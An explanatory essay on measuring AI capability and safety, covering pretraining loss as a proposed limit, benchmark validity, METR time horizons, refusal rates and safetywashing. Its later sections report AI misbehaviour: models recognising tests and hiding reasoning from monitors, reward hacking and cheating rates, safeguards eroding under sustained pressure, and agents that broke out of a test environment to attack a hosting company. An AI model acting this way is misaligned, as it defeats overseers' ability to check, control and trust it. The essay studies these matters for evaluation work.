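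A perfect predictor would give every actual token a probability of 1 and have a loss of 0. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss when the loss uses the natural logarithm, as it usually does, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the actual token a probability of about 37% on average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. These are geometric averages, which very low probabilities pull down more than they would an ordinary average.

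There are good reasons to expect loss to track capability. A model that predicts the next line of a proof well has to have learned something about proofs. Du et al. (2024) found that models with the same loss performed equally well on a range of tasks, even if they differed in size and in how much text they were trained on. On some tasks, models guessed at random until their loss fell below a certain threshold. Loss therefore predicted performance without any need to know a model's size or how much data it was trained on. But the result held for models with the same body of training text, method of splitting text into tokens and model design, and companies vary all three.

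### The case for loss as a shared yardstick

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for loss in a post OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He argued that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later steps, such as reinforcement learning, mostly draw them out. He then compared OpenAI's models by their loss and what they could do. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the first ChatGPT. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in writing, which led to today's reasoning models. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed powerful skills in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began once it upgraded to a model at about 0.76.

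Benchmarks can't compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and GPT-4. The tests that suited GPT-2 were nearly useless by the time of GPT-4, which got almost everything right, and GPT-2 would fail nearly every modern test. Loss can be measured for both models, and it can also be used to anticipate skills that nobody has written a test for. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had already reached 0.732.

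He proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they meet a concrete milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would be based on "perplexity and other measurements", so he did not propose using loss alone.

The history he gives is weaker evidence than it looks. thezvi, a blog that follows AI developments, asks how much of the link between lower loss and better mathematics comes from everything improving over time. Between GPT-3.5 and the models of late 2026, OpenAI also improved its reinforcement learning and gave its models longer to reason, so a plot of mathematical skill against either of these would show a similar rise. The blog also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that the thresholds weren't clear in advance. Someone who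 learns the next model's loss can therefore expect it to be better, but can't calculate which skills it will have.

Pachocki names this detachment from any particular task as one of four weaknesses. The others are that developers can't easily compare their losses, that loss doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and that nobody knows the floor, the lowest achievable loss, which makes it hard to judge the size of an improvement. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 13% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.3, but 38% if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

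### Equal loss and unequal capability

Kaplan's reply concentrates on the advances that loss misses. He set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 and 凤凰网 both report the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
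| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o1 and o3 into reasoning models. They score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, but their losses are almost the same as GPT-4o's.

Suppose developers had agreed not to build any model with a loss below 0.89. That agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5, which has a loss of 0.876, but allowed the more capable o3, which has a loss of 0.902. Any limit between those two losses would have had the same result, and a limit high enough to rule out o3 would also have ruled out GPT-4.5.

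If the target property is an index score of at least 140, o1 and o3 have it and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 don't. Using low loss to tell the two groups apart gives an AUROC of 0.375, which is worse than guessing (the tie between GPT-4o and o1 counts as half). Kaplan chose these models to make a point, so this result doesn't estimate how loss performs in general. But one counterexample is enough to reject a limit that depends on loss alone, and a difference in age can't explain this one because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and o3 within about two months of each other.

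Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, but their index scores were about 130, 133 and 140. Products that share one pretrained model should have equal losses, because loss is a property of that model and later training can't change it. The three Sonnets may therefore count as a single case.

Over a wider range, loss does much better. 凤凰网 gives both figures for ten Anthropic models, three of them unreleased:

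| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
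| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 41 of the 42 pairs with different losses, the model with the lower loss has the higher index. In the other pair, the internal model from August had the lower loss but scored slightly below Opus 5.5. Sorting the same models by date predicts their order about equally well. The table supports the claim that loss falls as models improve, but it can't show that knowing a model's loss helps much once we know when it was built.

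Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer that has a base model with a very low loss can expect to turn it into something at least fairly capable. A higher loss doesn't show that the finished model is weak, because heavy reinforcement learning might have made it far more capable than its loss suggests. Loss is therefore better evidence that a system is capable than that it isn't, and a safety limit needs both kinds of evidence. Whether a system is classified correctly also depends on where the class boundary is set. GPT-4.5 is a correct catch if the worrying level of capability starts at an index of 135, but a false alarm if it starts at 140. In both cases, o3 is a miss.

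### Comparing losses between developers

Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 in Anthropic's figures. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models in the world in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761 in OpenAI's. Claude 1 is the weaker model despite its lower loss. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two loss curves are comparable, as Faisal notes.

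Loss per token is hard to compare across models, partly because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text. The first splits it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, while the second splits it into 200 longer tokens and has a loss of 1.00 per token. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the text equally well, although the second model's loss per token is 25% higher. Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes the difference. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting loss this way, as bits per byte.

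The same problem could affect comparisons within one company. thezvi warns that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually needs fewer tokens for the same text. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, and some of the flat stretch in the curve after GPT-4 would be an artefact of the change.

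A score in bits per byte still depends on which text is used for the test. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says OpenAI tested its models on a fixed snapshot of company code that it kept out of training. Code may suit current models, which developers train heavily on programming, but Pachocki says it is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Models could also score better on code that resembles their own developer's. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might result from how the company measured it, which thezvi thinks is possible but doubts. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of test text is small.

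Developers can solve much of this if they cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text. The model used the same tokenizer and had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are in the same units, but the companies could compare them only because OpenAI shared private code. Without a common test set, researchers would have to convert one loss into another. Researchers at the Kempner Institute are working on this and have related the losses of models trained on one dataset to those of models trained on others.

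### What happens when loss becomes a limit

Loss is informative partly because researchers work hard to lower it. A limit would give developers a reason to report a higher loss. Kaplan appeals to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it, and 凤凰网 reports several ways this could happen. Developers normally make smaller training adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, but they could change that schedule and recover the benefit in later training. They could also add other goals to the training, switch to a kind of model that doesn't learn by predicting the next token, or let their training text drift away from the format of the test text. None of these changes would necessarily weaken the finished product, and some could happen without any intention to cheat.

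A developer could make its loss look worse and give up almost no revenue, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To get a low index score, by contrast, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. Kaplan's argument is about incentives, and there was no agreed limit to game when he made it, so it doesn't show how much distortion would occur. But it does mean that the good record of loss as a research measure isn't enough evidence that it would work in a rule.

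A limit on loss might also change how developers build models. They could apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller base model, or move text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the intended task.

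As evidence he gives the results of an automated audit that rated bad behaviour in four models that had gone through later training at the same time. Lower scores are better:

| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The stronger base models behaved better in the audit. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and test recognition could also explain it, since Fable 5.2 was the best of the four at recognising that it was being tested. Four models from one company's training process are also too few to separate the effect of the base model from the effects of their other differences.

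Pachocki, by contrast, expects lower loss to make models better at recognising tests and harder to audit. OpenAI found that its models could do more without written reasoning as their loss fell, which leaves less for a human or a monitoring program to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan concedes part of Pachocki's argument but says that monitoring programs can improve along with the models. The same fall in loss may therefore make a model both better behaved and harder to check, so loss is a poor indicator of whether a model is safe or unsafe.

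### The steep fall of 2026

Early in 2025, Caputo cited growing evidence that pretraining was reaching a limit, and OpenAI's loss curve up to that time fits this description. thezvi notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. After GPT-5.2, the loss began to fall quickly, reaching 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

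METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed OpenAI's figures on 24 November. According to 凤凰网, it found that loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before, but that the Epoch Capabilities Index had not accelerated as much. The faster fall in loss is remarkable because, under a scaling law, each further improvement gets harder. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models.

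Together, Epoch AI's and METR's findings show that the index and OpenAI's loss have diverged twice, in opposite ways. From 2024 the index rose faster than before, while the loss hardly changed. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but the index didn't rise in proportion. The OpenAI figures in Kaplan's comparison show how much the relationship between the two measures varies. Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 176.4, the index rose by 27.4 points while loss fell by 0.141, about 70 times the earlier drop.

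This fits poorly with Pachocki's expectation that smaller falls in loss will bring larger gains as the loss nears its floor. He could reply that the index measures capability poorly at the top of its range, where many of its component benchmarks have few hard questions left. Reinforcement learning may also have been adding less in 2026 than before, with faster gains from pretraining making up the difference. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

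### Forecasting a base model

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers can train a series of small models with the same method, fit a scaling law to their losses and extend the curve to the size they intend to build. If the large model's loss is above the curve, something has probably gone wrong. If a new method lowers the whole curve in the small runs, it may be worth using in the large one. This works because the developer controls the conditions that Du et al. held fixed, and the forecast concerns the base model, before any reinforcement learning.

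Forecasts of loss are more dependable than forecasts of particular skills. Scores on some tasks improve smoothly as loss falls, while scores on others jump or change little, and small changes to a test's setup can alter the pattern. A developer can therefore predict that its next base model will be substantially better than its last without knowing whether it will be better at, say, finding flaws in software.

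Loss also provides an early forecast, because developers can measure it during pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that makes a model useful and, in some cases, dangerous. That gives them time to prepare tests and safeguards for a stronger model. Kaplan would still use loss for this purpose, alongside measurements of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

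## What does one test score say about capability?

Unlike pretraining loss, a benchmark score comes from testing the finished model on actual tasks. When a model does well on a mathematics benchmark, some readers conclude that it is good at mathematics, and others that it is a strong model overall. The second conclusion is usually safer, even though the test is named for mathematics.

### The general capability factor

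A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, even if the tests seem to have little in common. People's scores on mental tests follow the same pattern, which led the psychologist Charles Spearman to propose in 1904 that a general factor, *g*, influences them all. The *general capability factor* is the equivalent for AI models, the common component that makes a system's scores on different tests rise and fall together.

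Researchers extract it from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 1, then calculate how strongly each pair of columns correlates. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out the standard statistical model. With a single factor, it treats each score as a sum:

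score = loading × general factor + remainder

Each system has its own value of the general factor, each test has its own loading, and the remainder covers everything else that affects the score. If two tests have only the general factor in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Researchers use software to find the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. If some tests still have higher correlations than these products, they add another factor for that group.

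Two earlier studies that Kearns summarises found widespread agreement between tests. Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tests across 29 models. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from a set of 3,862, leaving 591, and found an average correlation of 0.73. In their data, one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, with an average loading of 0.81.

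A single score on a test with a loading of 0.81 is a fair guide to a model's overall rank. If scores follow a bell curve, the model that scores higher on such a test is also more capable overall in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The mistakes mostly involve models that are similar in overall capability.

One score is a weaker guide to a particular skill than to general capability. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above average on a mathematics test with this loading. The best estimate of its general capability is 1.62 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.59. For the remainder, which is the part of the score that general capability doesn't explain, the best estimate is 1.17 when rescaled in the same way, with a typical error of 0.81. The remainder includes mathematical talent, but also luck, familiarity with the answer format, and the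 effects of leaked answers or refusals. The score is therefore decent evidence that the model is better than most others at mathematics, largely because it is probably better at most things, but much poorer evidence that mathematics is a special strength.

The general factor may miss the dangerous skill an evaluator is looking for. A small model trained heavily on virology, for example, could have mediocre general capability and still be a greater concern than more capable models.

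### Agreement between tests of one ability

Scores on a mathematics benchmark with convergent and discriminant validity should correlate more strongly with scores on another mathematics benchmark than with scores on a history quiz. Kearns looked for this pattern in the results of 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater when the collection was compiled. The questions were all multiple choice, and the scoring program counted the option the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so no model could lose marks by refusing.

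The 19 sets correlated at 0.64 on average. The highest correlation, 0.93, was between two sets that both require a model to recall the attributes of items in a list. The lowest, 0.11, was between a set about sports and one about working out who is lying. Again assuming bell curves, two models rank in the same order on both sets about 89% of the time at a correlation of 0.93, 73% at 0.64 and 54% at 0.11. So similar tests can agree far more than dissimilar ones, although these two pairs are the extremes of 171 and are weak evidence about the rest.

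Kearns then compared ways of explaining the whole table. The standard statistical model produced one dominant factor, accounting for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. Kearns's version lets an AI model's number of parameters influence each of its abilities. It also replaces the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since scores level off near 100% and near the score expected from guessing. This version produced three main factors, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. The first is strongest on counting and simple formulas, and the second on sarcasm and judgements about cause and effect. The third is strongest on keeping track of a sequence of events and appears mostly in the largest models.

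These groups make sense, which is some evidence that the tests can distinguish between abilities. But the software could group the tests in any way that fit the data, and Kearns interpreted the groups afterwards. A stricter study would name the groups in advance. Ilić and Gignac tried that with categories from human psychology and couldn't get an acceptable fit.

Model size clearly matters, but the results don't support Kearns's stronger conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for it. The three factors have almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%) with the S-shaped curve alone as with the curve and the adjustment for size, so the curve broke up the dominant factor and the adjustment did very little. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. When Kearns tried to predict the best scores on each of the 19 sets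 of questions, size alone did worse every time than either method that used a model's scores on the other 18. Something other than parameter count makes some models better in general, and better training is an obvious candidate.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 4,395 models, because many of them are probably retrained versions of the same base models. Unlike Ilić and Gignac, Kearns didn't remove these retrained versions.

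### Benchmarks without an agreed definition

A test can't be a good guide to an ability if nobody has settled what that ability is. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which can be defined in many ways. About 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition.

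Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users wanted. About a third compared the benchmark with others for a similar ability, which would show whether it measures the same thing. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores, so readers of most papers couldn't tell whether a small lead was more than chance.

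The reviewers' judgements were only moderately consistent. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. A different panel could therefore have produced somewhat different percentages, but they would have to change a lot for the overall results to be good.

Some of the problems Bean and colleagues describe weaken inferences about a specific skill much more than inferences about general capability. AIME contestants can't use calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model with a high AIME score may still make mistakes when the numbers are large. About a fifth of the benchmarks also require answers in a special format, so a model can reach the right answer and still be marked wrong. Stronger models tend to handle both difficulties better, so a test may still rank models correctly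 even when its name misdescribes what it measures.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known single measure of AI capability is METR's, which is expressed as a length of time. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors closely study METR's chart, and AI companies compete for the highest score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people who share the chart often want others to conclude that models are improving so fast they may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

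METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the AI model on each task six times and fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for probabilities, to predict success from the human time:

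ln(odds of success) = slope × log₂(time horizon ÷ human time)

When the human time equals the time horizon, the right-hand side is 0 and the odds of success are even. The time horizon is therefore the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success. The slope determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of about 0.6 for METR's original set of tasks. At that slope, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

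A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human, not how long the model can work alone, as people often assume. AI agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nobody could have predicted from the horizon alone which group a new task would belong to.

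### The ceiling effect

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the task length at which its success rate drops to half, at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further upward than downward because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model. METR can't locate the horizon without tasks that the model fails. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, METR can rule out a short horizon but can barely limit how long it could be.

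Every test becomes worse at separating systems once most of them pass it, which is called the *ceiling effect*. Suppose one model has 2.7 times another's odds of getting any question right. On a test where the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 73%. If the questions are so easy that the weaker model scores 99%, the stronger one scores about 99.6%. On a 200-question test, the gap shrinks from 46 questions to about one, even though the models differ as much as before. A few mistakes in the answer key could hide a gap that small.

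An old, easy benchmark can still screen out weak models long after it has stopped distinguishing between strong ones. If 99% of systems with some advanced skill pass and 90% of those without it also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a system has the skill by only 1.1, but a failure divides them by ten.

METR has kept adding harder tasks, and its January 2026 expansion lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. Measuring the rest would be expensive, because timing two specialists on each of 30 forty-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work. By May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it was warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

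The next big revision came on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every 7 months in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025. The rise from 12 hours to 27 partly reflects the change in tasks. METR had already found in January that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

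METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues also found progress on tasks that are hard to score, but a time horizon in hours describes performance on tasks that can be checked.

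### Are the tasks realistic?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can check the results. METR (2026) acknowledges that none involves interaction with a person, although most projects that take people months require collaboration. METR's own checks support the critics. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

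Data from inside AI companies suggest how large the gap is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve through the midpoints of those ranges reaches 50% success at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. The ratio is rough because the models and tasks differ.

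Much of that difference could come from how each organisation measures human time. METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, but someone who already knows the project may finish far sooner. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that newcomers can take up to ten times as long. A tenfold difference would account for nearly all of the gap at 50% success.

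Naam argues that the real gap is much larger. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, but METR didn't measure these horizons. They come from a rule of thumb that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, and errors in the conversion could account for some of the gap. Naam's objection still applies to using a horizon to predict how much of a working researcher's day AI can take over.

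### Is 50% the right level?

The success rate used to measure capability can change which model looks best, and few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record at a 50% success rate, with a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. At 80%, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

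METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and that it expects the same at higher levels. This supports using the chart to measure progress over time, but not to judge what a given model can do reliably, because the two horizons for Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of almost 11.

The formula shows why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a slope of about 0.4, and extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of roughly seven seconds. That estimate isn't credible, because it depends on the curve keeping its shape far from most of the data, and a few broken tasks that no model could pass would change it substantially. Measuring reliability at that level would require many more very short tasks. But for a danger that needs only one success in several attempts, even the 50% level may be too strict.

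### Does it apply outside software?

When METR measured time horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A system with a 12-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in another field.

The finding of similar growth covers only the kinds of work where METR's method fits. METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if human time barely predicted whether models would succeed, which is reasonable because a horizon means little there. For benchmarks with only a published overall score, METR also had to assume the slope of 0.6 from its software tasks.

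Progress may be less even than the chart suggests. Epoch AI found faster improvement on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. Success also varies widely by task within AI research. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

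A high rank on a general measure does not guarantee that a system can do a job to an employer's standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

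## Can one kind of behaviour show that a system is safe?

Knowing what a system can do isn't enough to predict what it will do. To judge that, developers and outside testers mostly look at whether it refuses harmful requests, how often it cheats on tasks, how its conduct scores in an automated audit, and how often its written reasoning mentions a shortcut it used. When the target property is safety, a false positive is an unsafe system that does well on the test.

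| Marker | What people infer from it | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | It won't help people do harm | Not knowing the answer, a separate filter, caution about everything |
| Rarely cheats on tasks | It does the job the user intended | Tasks it can easily do honestly, shortcuts it didn't notice, an explicit rule against them |
| Low automated misalignment score | It doesn't deceive, sabotage or exceed its permissions | Bad behaviour that the auditor didn't provoke or the grader didn't recognise |
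| Seldom admits to shortcuts in its reasoning | It seldom takes them | Taking them without writing about it |

Test recognition can produce all four.

### Refusals

Models can decline questions for reasons unrelated to harm. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined up to 70% of the factual questions they were unsure about. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more things up. Despite this similarity, o3 behaved most robustly in the test scenarios, while o4-mini was among the models more willing to help with misuse such as drug synthesis.

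A refusal rate also depends on the mix of requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Such a rate treats every kind of harmful request as equally common. They propose a correction:

harmful requests answered = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests

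The example is Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. The refusal rates come from a benchmark, and the shares come from a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Answered per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

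The last column applies the formula to the other two. The paper prints different results for the bottom two rows, and its figure for violence, about 11,500 per million, can't be right because it exceeds the number of requests.

The model refuses sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones but would still answer about six times as many sexual requests. This estimate assumes that the benchmark's prompts resemble what people type. It also ignores severity, and 11 answers about self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 sexual ones. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

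Someone determined to get a forbidden answer can keep asking. If a model refuses 97.8% of the time and each attempt is independent, 50 attempts have a 67% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence does seem to work. According to IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, the security company Gray Swan found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse gradually fail under sustained pressure.

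### Safety tests that follow capability

A system may also do well on a safety test just because it is good at tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out the first large study of this problem. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a close relative of the general capability factor, based on 12 tests that covered mathematics, medicine and common sense among other subjects. The weights came from principal component analysis, which chooses them to spread the models out as much as possible:

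capability score = the sum, over the 12 tests, of (weight × rescaled score)

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores. Finally, for each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability score. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

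Two popular tests of "alignment with human preferences" closely followed capability. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a correlation of 0.787 with the capability score. The correlation for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, was 0.621. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at only 0.675 on average. Training compute predicted the rankings about as well as the capability score did, with correlations of 0.798 for MT-Bench and 0.615 for Chatbot Arena.

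More capable models also tended to score higher on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral norms, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. They did not tend to score higher on tests of social bias, and they did worse on WMDP, where knowledge useful for making weapons counts as unsafe. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which tests would be independent of capability, so they recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

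In psychology, the *jangle fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that two measures differ because they have different names. If a developer trains a bigger model and its alignment score goes up, the rise may reflect the same improvement that raised its mathematics score. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for advertising such a rise as progress on safety.

If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.787 between capability and MT-Bench scores means that the more capable model also does better on MT-Bench in about 80% of pairs. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 0.4 as low, but at 0.4 the more capable model still scores higher in 64% of pairs. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is also compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, so the cutoff doesn't cleanly separate safety tests that track capability from those that are independent of it.

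A high correlation between safety and capability scores means that the safety test adds little to what the capability scores already show. The test can still be right about safety, because more capable systems make fewer accidental mistakes, so one kind of safety does improve with capability. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also have a correlation of about zero with capability.

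Ren and colleagues want research goals that can be separated from capability, whereas Yu and colleagues think safety arises from the interaction between a system, its users and the setting. The skill that helps a chemistry student can also help a poisoner, and GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could never have helped design a weapon. Subtracting capability from a safety score would therefore leave out part of the danger. Both views are right, but about different claims. Anyone who claims a training method made a model better behaved should have to show that capability doesn't explain the result, but an estimate of how much harm a model could do has to include capability.

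The 2026 review also found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks test only for well-understood risks and just two test for entirely unforeseen ones, a gap that no correlation would reveal.

### Cheating rates

A model cheats when it gets a good score without doing the task, for example by copying a hidden answer key. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and reinforcement learning can accidentally teach it. In the best-known case, from July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

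Gray Swan published cheating rates for current models on 1 December 2026. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions. This makes them more independent than most published safety data.

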